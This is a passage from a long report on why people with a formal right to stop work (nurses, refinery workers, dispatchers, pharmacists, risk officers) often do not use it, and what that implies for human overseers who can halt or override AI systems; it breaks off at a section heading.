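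The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and stayed there for the rest of the 18-month follow-up. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4. The mean is a better guide to the size of the improvement, because a unit can report zero infections by chance. A unit with 500 catheter-days per quarter and a true rate of 1.4 would average 0.7 infections a quarter and report none in about half of its quarters. The improvement was still large. After allowing for hospital size and type, Pronovost and colleagues put it at 66 percent.

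The Michigan project couldn't afford observers for the insertions, so nobody knows how often nurses stopped a doctor. Pronovost and colleagues also say they couldn't separate the effects of the programme's different parts.

### Why infections fell if nurses would not speak up

In 2010 Pronovost wrote a commentary for the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that seems to contradict all this. The law firm Patrick Malone Law quotes the passage on its website. Nurses in participating hospitals were asked to imagine a new nurse who sees a senior physician ignoring the checklist, and to say whether the nurse would speak up and whether the physician would comply. They almost always answered, "there is no way the nurse would speak up".

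These nurses probably worked outside the original Michigan hospitals, since the passage is about a later programme to spread the method to other states. If they had worked in the Michigan hospitals, the fall in infections there would be hard to explain. In many of the other states, fewer than 20 percent of hospitals had volunteered, and most hospitals had not reduced their infections. In the units that had succeeded, staff encouraged nurses to question doctors, according to *Lessons from efforts to reduce hospital-acquired infections* (Medical Xpress, 2010), a Johns Hopkins press release.

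Two interviews with Pronovost fit this reading. In Klein and McCarthy's *A Conversation with Peter Pronovost About Patient Safety*, he says he asked much the same question of leaders at hospitals that claimed to use the checklist but still had high infection rates, and they laughed at him. He told AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, that staff in Michigan credited a change of culture and were now "okay questioning each other". If he is right, the two findings are consistent, because the checklist failed where nurses couldn't enforce it. However, this account depends heavily on one man's conversations about his own programme, and he gives no count of the answers.

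Even if some of the nurses worked in Michigan, infections could have fallen for other reasons. Pronovost asked about the hardest case, a new nurse facing a senior doctor. A nurse who would never challenge the head of surgery might correct a resident every week, and if residents insert many of the catheters, that could prevent a lot of infections. The Michigan project didn't record who inserted the catheters.

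Doctors may also have followed the rules because someone with a form was watching them. Dobbin and Kalev describe a similar effect, "evaluation apprehension", in managers, who hire more carefully when they expect a review. If so, nurses would rarely need to stop a doctor, and could still doubt that they would dare to.

Better supplies would have helped whether or not anyone spoke up, because doctors usually use the disinfectant that is in the kit. When the project began, only 19 percent of the hospitals included the disinfectant chlorhexidine in their intensive-care units' kits. Pronovost and colleagues wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 84 percent did.

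Infections in Michigan might also have been falling anyway. England repeated the programme in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011 and reached a similar final rate, 1.48. But Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) report in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that infections fell just as fast in units still waiting to join. They visited 17 of the participating units and found that one had transformed its practices, five had stepped up work already under way and 11 had changed little. The English health service had been promoting the same rules since 2007, and some staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. The English result is therefore weak evidence against an effect in Michigan, where the checklist was new. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in another setting, where hospitals that used the programme did better than the general trend.

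The Michigan programme probably prevented infections, but it can't show how much the nurses' power to stop doctors contributed. Researchers would need counts of both violations and stops in each unit to measure that, and only the small Hopkins study comes close to providing them.

### Surgeons and the surgical pause

In a surgical pause, the team stops just before an operation to check details such as the patient's name, the procedure and the part of the body. Nurses often call the pause, backed by hospital policy. *Silence, power and communication in the operating room* (Gardezi, Lingard and colleagues, 2009) describes two nurses in Toronto who tried to call one.

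The surgeon was chatting with the anaesthetist when one nurse quietly asked for the pause. The scrub nurse, who hands over the instruments, repeated the request, but the surgeon took no notice. The scrub nurse, by now holding the scalpel, asked again, and a trainee surgeon replied that they didn't know what they were going to do and might not do anything. When the anaesthetist said the patient had no allergies, the surgeon sarcastically answered "Oh good". The surgeon soon asked whether they could start, and the scrub nurse handed over the first instrument.

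The hospital's rule supported her, and she could have kept the scalpel until the team had finished the checks, but then she would have been the person delaying the operation. The account doesn't mention anyone senior she could have called, as the nurses at Johns Hopkins could.

Gardezi and colleagues' observers watched just over 700 operations in three hospitals, involving 11 surgeons, 116 nurses and 74 anaesthetists. The researchers describe only this pause in detail and don't report how often surgeons ignored or mocked other pauses, so we can't tell from the study whether this was typical. The case is better evidence of how a doctor can defeat a formal right without refusing to comply, because this surgeon allowed a pause of sorts, and a hospital that counted pauses might well have counted it.

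Many of the difficulties the observers recorded concerned the nurses' official responsibilities, such as sterility and the instrument count. In one operation, a nurse asked a surgeon three times whether he had disinfected the patient's skin. He said yes each time but didn't mention that the solution he had used is invisible when dry, which would probably have settled the matter.

Nurses who persisted could get their way, but it could hurt their reputation. One asked a surgeon several times to change his gloves before he did. The observers later noticed that they had described her as "agitated" in their own notes. Surgeons called another nurse, who was monitoring sterility, a "drill sergeant". Gardezi and colleagues ask how loudly a nurse can speak before her coworkers treat her tone as the problem. That question also matters for any organization that tells its junior staff to be assertive.

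### Disrespect, and a hospital with part-time doctors

Mawuena, Mannion and colleagues (2024) argue in *Professional disrespect between doctors and nurses* that rank is only part of the problem. They interviewed 57 nurses at three hospitals in an unnamed West African country, along with two representatives of the national nurses' association. Nurses described doctors who shouted at them, told them to shut up or asked whether they had been to medical school. When one nurse told a surgeon to shut up in return, the hospital demanded a written explanation from the nurse.

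Some nurses retaliated against doctors who had been rude to them by withholding help, which Mawuena and colleagues call "punitive silence". One nurse watched three senior doctors repeatedly fail to give a spinal anaesthetic because the patient was in the wrong position. He said nothing until they asked him, then moved the patient and succeeded at the first attempt. Assertiveness training would have done little for this patient, because the nurse wasn't afraid of being wrong.

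Whether nurses spoke up also depended on whose work it was. Many were confident raising concerns about nursing matters but kept quiet about doctors' decisions, such as whether a patient needed surgery. A nurse who looked after patients waking from anaesthesia said she couldn't really talk in the operating theatre but would step in once the patient reached "my side". In Abbott's terms, the nurses defended their own jurisdiction and stayed out of the doctors', even when they thought a doctor was wrong.

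Superiors could also overrule a nurse who did refuse. Nurse anaesthetists sometimes declined a case as unsafe and told their superior, a physician, why. The surgeon would then telephone the same superior, who ordered the nurse to go ahead. At Johns Hopkins, by contrast, a nurse could call a senior doctor to overcome a resident's objections.

The exception was a private hospital of about 30 beds, where the nursing manager had more authority over daily operations, including doctors' behaviour. Most of the doctors worked there only part-time, while her job was to run the hospital. The difference was in who managed the hospital, since the doctors were no less qualified and nobody had trained the nurses to be braver.

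This is weak evidence for a general rule, however. Only six of the 57 nurses worked at the private hospital, and one of them described a challenge that failed. A nurse in charge had questioned a doctor's prescription and then declined to give the drug. The doctor said angrily that it wasn't her duty to tell him what to do, and gave it himself. The patient died, and the nurse who told the story attributed the death to a reaction to the drug. The nurse in charge could refuse to take part, as Adam Hart did in Henderson, but she couldn't stop the treatment. The study relies on nurses' accounts, without the doctors' versions or any check of the medical records.

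### Junior doctors in the same position

Doctors in training have the same education as the people above them, so their silence is harder to explain by a gap in knowledge. For *Facing hierarchy* (2022), Garber, Posner and colleagues put eight obstetrics residents through a simulated birth in Ottawa. The baby's heart tracing called for an urgent caesarean, but the supervising physician, secretly played by a more senior resident following a script, would not agree to one.

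Some residents reported the tracing and left the decision to the supervisor. Others chose their facts and words to lead the supervisor to the right conclusion, and one avoided phrases like "this baby might die" as too explicit. The most assertive were ready to confront the supervisor or move the patient to the operating room themselves. Residents who gave way often told themselves that the responsibility had passed to the supervisor, or that half an hour would probably make no difference. One worried that objecting would hurt their chances of a job.

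They all knew that a fellow resident was playing the supervisor, but they still felt outranked. Several said they would have turned to nurses or other colleagues for support in real life, and one missed having a charge nurse in the simulation. Finding an ally quickly may matter as much for them as it did for the nurses who received the Valium order. With eight participants, the study is too small to show how common these tactics are.

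### What makes people more likely to speak up

Hospitals usually respond with training, which often includes a standard phrase to use. Under the "two-challenge rule", borrowed from aviation, a person whose concern gets no proper answer raises it again, then takes stronger action, such as calling someone else. A US government course called TeamSTEPPS teaches staff to say that they are concerned, then that they are uncomfortable, then that this is a safety issue. Nurses who know such phrases don't have to invent a polite objection under pressure, and listeners can recognize the phrases as a warning.

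The trials have mixed results. May Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught the two-challenge rule to 40 trainee anaesthetists between two simulated cases, and the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in the second case. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Zeev Friedman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 50 residents to either a lesson on challenging a superior or general training in handling a crisis. Two weeks later, in a simulated emergency, a senior anaesthetist made clearly wrong decisions, and the residents who had taken the lesson challenged him more effectively than the others did.

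Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave 71 practising anaesthetists a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, half of them before a simulated operation and half after it. Those who had already had the workshop were no more likely than the others to object to a mistake by a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthetist. In discussions afterwards, the anaesthetists said it helped to have a set way to raise a concern, to know the other person and to get a second opinion. The most common obstacle was uncertainty about whether there was a problem.

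Trainees may have more to learn from such a lesson than experienced doctors, who have settled habits. But all three trials used doctors and simulators, so they don't show whether a trained nurse would stop a real surgeon six months later, or whether patients would be safer. Training is probably a useful supplement but a poor choice as the only measure.

The senior person's behaviour seems to matter more. Psychological safety is the belief that people can ask a question, admit a mistake or object without being humiliated or punished. In *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 intensive-care units for newborns. Higher-status staff generally felt safer, and doctors felt safest. In units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions, everyone felt safer and the gap between occupations was smaller. Units with more psychological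 safety also put more effort into improving their care.

The survey was taken at one time, so outspoken staff making their leaders more inclusive may partly explain the result. Nembhard and Edmondson also didn't count how often anyone stopped a doctor. Inviting staff to speak up doesn't always work. In one of the Toronto operations, a surgeon kept leaving an instrument where the scrub nurse had to climb down from her stool to fetch it. Several times over 45 minutes, he asked her just to tell him when it was there. She told him once, very quietly, and then went back to climbing down to fetch it.

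*The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety* (Machen, Jani and colleagues, 2019) reviews 42 studies, including one in which two-thirds of an American sample of nurses called themselves "prudent" with authority, meaning they would speak up only if they thought they had the proper authority. A written power to stop a procedure could make these nurses more willing to speak up, especially if the doctors also know about it. The Johns Hopkins checklist, reproduced in AHRQ's *Central Line Insertion Care Team Checklist*, tells the person assisting to notify the doctor of any deviation and "stop the procedure until corrected". A nurse who follows that instruction is doing an assigned task, so the doctor has less reason to take it personally.

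A pause before each procedure may help for a similar reason. A speaker in an AHRQ training script suggests that going through the safety steps together helps team members get to know one another, which makes it easier to raise a concern later. The Toronto episode shows that this depends on the senior doctor taking part.

### What should carry over to AI oversight

People will probably use a power to stop others more readily when the rule is specific and the violation is visible. The Hopkins nurses were checking whether a doctor had washed and used the right drapes, which requires no argument about medicine. Hart had a harder case to make, because deciding that a standard dose of fluid was wrong for one patient took clinical judgment. A hospital could turn that judgment into a rule that nobody may start fluids in response to a sepsis alert if the patient is on dialysis. A recruiter could similarly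 have a rule to disregard any score based on a garbled transcript. Such rules cover only the faults that people have foreseen, so overseers will still need to argue about the others.

Employees who can suspend an AI system will also need someone to call for support. Paging the attending physician worked for nurses at Johns Hopkins because the unit had decided in advance whom the attending would support. A company that gives an employee authority to suspend a system should make the same decision in advance, because the manager who wants the system running can appeal to the same person.

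Surveys that ask employees whether they would override an AI system deserve little trust. Hofling's nurses behaved quite differently from what others predicted, and the doubts that Pronovost heard don't show how often nurses stopped a doctor. An organization would learn more by planting a known error and seeing who objects, or by counting violations and interventions as the Hopkins unit did.

Silent corrections are another likely problem. One of the studies that Machen and colleagues reviewed found that pharmacists caught and fixed doctors' prescribing errors, but it had no examples of pharmacists telling the doctor. This protects the patient, but the doctor may make the same mistake again. The Dutch intelligence officers similarly replaced the crime predictions with their own advice, and the people who ran the system learned nothing from it.

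Fear of a colleague's reaction should matter less with AI, because software can't shout at a nurse or damage her career. If that fear were the main obstacle, people would find it easier to override an AI system than to stop a surgeon. But the overseer often has to disagree with a person of higher status who bought the system, wrote the protocol around it or already accepted its advice, as Hart did with the charge nurse.

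People who oversee AI may face more uncertainty than nurses do. A doctor can explain an order, and a nurse who has worked with that doctor for years knows when to worry. Many AI systems can't give a reliable explanation, and a vendor's update can change how they behave. An overseer may then be like the nurses with the unfamiliar drug, who had little to judge by except the caller's apparent authority.

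Stopping an AI system can also disrupt more work than stopping a doctor. A resident who forgot to wash can do so in a minute and then continue the procedure. Halting an AI system may force a whole department to work by hand for a week, so an overseer will want much better evidence before doing it. The nursing studies are therefore a poor guide to halts, though they are a reasonable guide to overrides.

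A doctor who knows that a nurse is checking may also become more careful, which is one of the likelier explanations for the fall in infections in Michigan. But a software alert won't improve just because a nurse is watching it. If doctors' greater care caused much of the fall in Michigan, overseers who watch only the software's outputs will achieve less than the nurses did, unless the people who choose and configure the system also expect someone to check their decisions.

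## Why people with a right to stop work often do not use it

Oil refineries, building sites and utilities commonly give every worker stop-work authority, a formal right to halt any job that looks unsafe. In some serious accidents, investigators found that workers had this right and saw trouble but carried on. Accident reports can help show where the right fails, but they can't show how often it works, because they leave out the times when somebody stopped a job and no accident followed.

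To stop work, a worker has to notice the fault, trust their own judgment, dare to act and get others to obey. Small losses add up, so if workers succeeded at each step four-fifths of the time, only 41 percent of faults would lead to a stop. If the organization then punishes the worker who stopped, the next person will be less willing.

### A leaking pipe in Richmond

On August 6, 2012, a pipe began to leak in the crude oil unit at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Company policy allowed anyone there to stop the work, but the unit kept running while workers removed insulation around the leak (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2015). Some of them were uneasy about being so close to flammable liquid. Some recommended a shutdown, but they left the decision to the managers present, and nobody formally invoked the right to stop. One employee told investigators that the head operator was handling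 the decisions, so "once I gave my opinion, I walked away". The pipe then ruptured and the leak caught fire. The fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention (*CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote*, 2015).

Workers at the refinery had used the same right successfully when a colleague skipped a step, lacked protective equipment or was working in bad weather. Those stops probably delayed work by minutes. Shutting down a crude unit is far more disruptive, and anyone who ordered it would have had to contradict a group that seemed to agree.

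Chevron accepted several of the findings but said the report inaccurately described its safety culture. The company cited surveys in which employees and contractors said they felt supported (Insurance Journal, 2015). The surveys may well be accurate, since workers did stop small jobs, but a general question about support is a poor test of whether someone would shut down part of a refinery.

### Noticing the fault

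In September 2022, two brothers died in a fire at a BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) counted 3,712 alarms in roughly the 12 hours before the fire, about five a minute. The alarms distracted the control-room operators and delayed their response to the ones that mattered. Highly flammable liquid naphtha filled a drum that normally held only gas. The brothers released it onto the ground, possibly because they mistook it for a solution of water and amine, a chemical used to clean the gas. Nobody used stop-work authority or any other means to shut the unit down in time.

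Naphtha had overflowed into the same drum in 2019, but operators closed a valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces. The refinery added no engineered safeguard against another overflow, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report. The operators' success may have made the problem look smaller than it was.

AI can also make a fault harder to notice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier research to distinguish two mistakes people make with automated aids. They follow wrong advice (an error of commission), or they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it (an error of omission). A recruiter who reads only the top applications in a software ranking makes an error of omission whenever a good applicant is ranked near the bottom, and has no reason to override the ranking because they never see that application.

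### Trusting one's own judgment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

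These radiologists could see the images and were trained well enough to disagree with the suggestions. But the suggestions were simulated, and radiologists in a clinic might soon learn to distrust a product that was wrong so often. The experiment is good evidence that expertise doesn't remove automation bias, but weaker evidence of how large the bias is in daily work.

People don't always defer to machines, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared nearly 1,600 members of the American public with West Point cadets. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, which fits Green's objection that overseers make both kinds of mistake.

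People seem more likely to accept an AI system's output when it is hard to check or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more as outputs become harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. Confidence may be part of the reason. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites research in which people who trusted automation more than their own judgment were more likely to follow it. The evidence it reviews on time pressure is mixed.

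Organizations often give the checking to junior staff because their time is cheaper, but these findings suggest that junior staff are the most likely to defer. Overseers could record their own answer before they see the machine's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so organizations will probably do it only for a sample of cases.

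### Daring to act, and getting others to obey

People who are sure something is wrong may still say nothing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2010 RAD Group study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who stepped in on only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and they doubted that they could stop the unsafe work. For construction workers in extreme heat, Sands et al., in *Toward an Understanding of Construction Workers' Decision to Stop Work*, point to pressure to meet production goals, financial incentives and conformity within the crew.

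Doubts about whether others will obey can be well founded. A second employee at Richmond described asking whether they should stop and reconsider, since the leak might be higher up than everyone thought. The managers replied that it was an emergency and the job had to go ahead immediately. Formally invoking the right to stop work might have forced them to comply, but the employee gave up, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

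### Blame for stopping, and blame for not stopping

*Emergency Shutdown Authority Negated*, on the safety website H2tools, describes a runaway reaction at an unnamed plant in which pressure and temperature rose rapidly. The plant's written procedures let the operator start an emergency shutdown without anyone else's approval, and training had covered this. The operator didn't start one, and the explosion that followed injured people and damaged the plant.

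The operator told investigators that a supervisor should have made the decision. People who had used their authority to stop work had faced a lot of second-guessing. Earlier investigators had listed things those operators could have done to keep the process running, and some of their reports had suggested discipline. The plant never disciplined anyone, but the reports still made this operator hesitate.

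Managers can also use the right to stop work to blame workers for an accident. After a fire killed four workers at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, in 1999, management said that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. Such blame is particularly unfair when workers had little real control.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

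A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a brake pedal, so she was not powerless, and she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself without trouble, and had left her as the last protection when it didn't.

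Blame can encourage people to stop a dangerous system, but only if they can stop it in practice. Blaming someone who lacked that power won't prevent the next accident, and it may just teach employees to refuse the oversight job or write memos to protect themselves.

### A model of the decision to halt

A simple model shows how an organization and its employee can agree about a risk and still want different things. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Call the chance that an AI system has a real fault *p*. Halting a sound system costs the organization *d* in downtime, and leaving a faulty one running costs *H* in harm. The model assumes that a faulty system will need the downtime sooner or later, so that downtime doesn't count against the halt. The expected cost of halting is then (1 − *p*) × *d*, and the expected cost of carrying on is *p* × *H*. Halting is the cheaper choice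 when

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *H*)

If harm would be 20 times as bad as unnecessary downtime, the organization should want a halt whenever the chance of harm is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. That includes cases where the system is very probably fine.

The employee has different costs. A false alarm costs them *c*, in embarrassment, an angry manager or a worse review. If they stay silent about a real fault, someone traces the silence to them with probability *q*, and they then pay *k*. By the same reasoning, the employee gains from a halt only when

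*p* > *c* / (*c* + *qk*)

Suppose an employee loses 4 points for a false alarm and 10 for staying silent about a fault if the silence is traced to them, which happens one time in five. They will halt the system only if they are at least 67 percent sure of a fault. At a 30 percent chance of a fault, halting lowers the organization's expected loss from 6 to 0.7 but raises the employee's from 0.6 to 2.8.

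| What the organization does | *c* | *q* | *k* | Employee halts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 67% |
| Doubles the penalty for silence | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 50% |
| Traces every silence | 4 | 1 | 10 | 29% |
| Makes false alarms almost free | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 9% |

With these numbers, reducing the consequences of a false alarm works much better than punishing silence more harshly. To reach 9 percent by punishment alone, the organization would have to make the penalty twenty times as large.

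The model leaves out a lot. Many people would stop a machine to protect a stranger, whatever the consequences for themselves, and the workers at Richmond were also protecting themselves. The organization may leave harm to outsiders out of *H*, so its own threshold can be too high as well. The model assumes that employees face no penalty for halting a faulty system, but the operator in H2tools' case expected criticism even for a justified shutdown. It also assumes that employees can estimate *p*, but a radiologist who has accepted the machine's wrong answer thinks *p* is close to zero and won't object even if there is no penalty for objecting. Finally, it includes only two choices, when in practice employees can also ask a colleague, slow down or pass the job to someone else.

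### Cords and handovers

Toyota's andon cord gives workers one of these intermediate choices. Pulling the cord first calls a team leader, and the production line usually keeps moving while the leader tries to fix the problem. The line stops if the leader hasn't fixed it by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation. The worker only has to decide that something may be wrong, and the leader shares the decision about what to do. A false alarm has almost no consequences for the worker and only requires a short walk by Toyota's team leader, so both *c* and *d* are low.

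Stop-work authority in energy and construction usually lacks this first step. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) drew on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and found that stopping depended on procedures, colleagues and the technical situation as well as a worker's own willingness. A policy that grants the authority therefore needs a workplace that supports it. David Provan, one of the researchers, later acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that they had never watched anyone decide to stop.

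*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports a three-month study of a water utility. Havinga rode with six repair crews and found that they frequently stopped work. Workers who drove out alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, often because another crew had better tools or more people. They told the dispatch office what the job needed and didn't have to justify the decision. One worker said that if you stop because you don't feel safe, "people take you seriously". Workers had also seen colleagues stop because of fatigue without being punished.

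Havinga and colleagues counted a job as stopped whenever the crew didn't finish it as planned, including one postponed so that customers would have water at dinner time. Their study therefore provides little evidence about whether these workers would defy a manager in an emergency, and Havinga accepts that some decisions are harder. But it suggests that employers can make many stops routine by treating them as decisions about who should do the job and when.

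The utility's safety checklists were much less effective. In theory, a crew that couldn't meet every item had to cancel the job or get special permission. All but one of the crews said that a checklist they had filled in that day contained something impossible. They ticked it, crossed it or left it blank, and carried on, because the next crew would face the same conditions. Havinga saw only one stop that followed from a checklist rule. That job was inside a railway corridor and needed an observer from the railway. Stopping was worth the trouble because the dispatch office could arrange an observer, making the next attempt safer. Employees will similarly have little reason to halt an AI system if they expect it to come back unchanged.

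### Rules that decide in advance

Some software companies take much of the decision to stop work away from individuals. In a practice Google popularized, a team sets a reliability target, such as 99.9 percent of requests succeeding over four weeks. The remaining 0.1 percent is its "error budget". If the service receives 10 million requests in that time, 10,000 can fail. Once more than that have failed, the team stops releasing changes, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. An engineer only has to report that the budget has run out, and doesn't have to accuse a colleague of careless work.

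Chevron did something similar after the fire, writing a leak response protocol to help workers decide how to handle a leaking pipe. They only need to judge whether the leak meets specific criteria, rather than weigh the whole risk while standing next to the pipe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board prefers this to stop-work authority, which depends on one person's assertiveness during an emergency.

But if nobody measures fairness, hiring software that gives unfairly low scores to people with foreign accents can return every score on time and never use up its error budget. A release freeze also stops only new changes, so it is little help if the version already running is the problem. And the executives who approve the rule can usually grant exceptions.

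### Dispatchers and pharmacists

A scheduled flight on an American airline can't leave without the consent of a dispatcher, a federally certified employee who works on the ground and usually earns less than the captain. Under federal rules, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the flight and may sign its release only if both believe it can be made safely. A dispatcher who is worried about the weather can keep the aircraft at the gate by not signing, without having to interrupt the captain.

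Pharmacists are in a similar position with doctors, since a prescription has no effect until a pharmacist fills it. American pharmacists are also themselves legally responsible for the opioids and other controlled drugs they dispense, so they can't simply say that a doctor prescribed the drugs.

A required signature puts a name on the record, so someone can nearly always trace a bad approval to the person who signed it. It also makes objecting easier, because nothing has started yet. In the model, if these changes raise *q* to 1 and lower *c* from 4 to 1, the employee's threshold drops from 67 percent to 9 percent.

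However, employers can still make refusing difficult. In 2025 the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to pay up to $350 million to settle US government claims that it had filled millions of unlawful prescriptions. The government alleged that the company had pressed its pharmacists to work too fast to check them properly. Walgreens did not admit liability. If the allegation is right, thousands of licensed pharmacists had a clear power to refuse but worked under conditions that made that power hard to use.

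### Bank risk officers

A chief risk officer at a bank has executive status that a dispatcher lacks, but faces traders and managers whose bonuses depend on taking risks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tests whether the officer's standing makes a difference. It covers 72 American bank holding companies that held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. Each bank's score on an index depended on four facts about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

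The main measure of risk was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of days in a year. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.64 percent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4 and 13.2 percent, depending on the method. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent, so a difference of that size would reduce it to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent.

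Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks took less risk when their risk officers had more standing, even when they compared each bank with itself over time. Part of this link may exist because cautious banks both take fewer risks and give risk officers more standing. There is some support for this explanation, since banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management in later years. But further tests suggest that changes in a bank's appetite for risk don't explain the whole link.

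A chief risk officer's standing probably matters more than whether the post exists. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, including those that did badly in the crisis. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only 43.5 percent of banks. The index doesn't record whether the officer reported to the board or could veto a trade, so it can't show that either arrangement works. It suggests that organizations should look at the rank and pay of whoever oversees AI, and at how active the board is, before they feel reassured by a new title.

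### The cost of too many stops

If an organization removed every penalty for false alarms, employees in the model would halt a system on the slightest suspicion, which is also a mistake. With the earlier numbers, the employee's threshold matches the organization's when the employee's penalty for a false alarm is 0.1. In practice nobody can set the penalty that precisely, but employees should face a small one, such as having to explain what they saw.

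Even the right number of halts will look excessive. If overseers halt work at the organization's threshold, a 5 percent chance of a real fault, it should expect 19 false alarms for every real fault, and those 20 halts together will cost as much as the harm they prevent. Halts on stronger evidence will catch a real fault more often, but a manager who judges overseers by how often they are right will push them to wait until they are nearly certain.

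False alarms also wear people out, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that they are a common reason people stop using automated aids. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, but clinicians who routinely dismiss alerts can easily dismiss an important one too.

Stopping work can itself be dangerous. If a water crew stops halfway through a job, someone has to fill in the hole or leave it open near a road. Similarly, turning off a sepsis alert because it misjudges dialysis patients removes the warning for everyone else. Turning it off only for dialysis patients would do less harm, so it would require less evidence.

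### Sign-off or halt

After the Tosco fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that planning a job well prevents more accidents than relying on workers to stop it. Once work has begun, the pressure to finish is greater, idle contractors and equipment cost money, and a worker may have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions. There is similar pressure to keep using an AI system once a company has bought it and built its routines around it, so withholding consent before the launch is easier than switching the system off afterwards.

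A sign-off can't catch faults that appear only in use. For example, nobody may think to test a sepsis alert on dialysis patients until a nurse sees it go wrong. The person who approved a system also has a reason to defend it later, because halting it suggests the approval was a mistake. Someone else should therefore have the power to halt it.

Flight dispatchers avoid part of this problem because they sign a new release for each flight, based on that day's weather. Most organizations approve an AI system once and then let it run until somebody objects. They could let each approval lapse after a few months or a major update. Someone would then have to sign again to keep the system in use, and an overseer with doubts could decline to sign rather than have to stop a running system.

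## Nurses, doctors and managers over clinical AI

American nurses have won a say over clinical AI in several union contracts since 2024. The published agreements at the University of California and Kaiser Permanente mostly let nurses hear about new tools and comment on them, but give them no power to halt a system. A nurse who disagrees with an alert usually still has to involve a doctor, and managers decide whether the hospital keeps the software.

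### A sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm hadn't allowed for his leukaemia. Leukaemia disturbs the white blood cell count, and many sepsis alerts treat an abnormal count as a sign of infection. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarizes what Beebe told the Wall Street Journal in 2023. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an override, and she could have faced discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for testing, which cost money and exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

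UC Davis disputed her account of the rules. It said that taking blood after a sepsis alert was recommended but not required, and that it didn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It added that a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

In both accounts the nurse calls a doctor, but they differ on whether she must wait for the doctor's consent and on what happens if she is wrong. If the hospital is right, a longtime nurse and union representative misunderstood her own authority, and newer colleagues probably did too. Either way, Beebe acted as if she couldn't override the alert.

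These protocols usually work as standing orders, which doctors approve in advance so that nurses can start without waiting. A nurse who ignores the alert therefore departs from a medical order, even though no doctor has looked at the patient. In Abbott's terms this is subordination, with the software determining when the doctors' order applies. This helps explain why Adam Hart's objection in Henderson sounded like defiance.

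### The BioButton pilot

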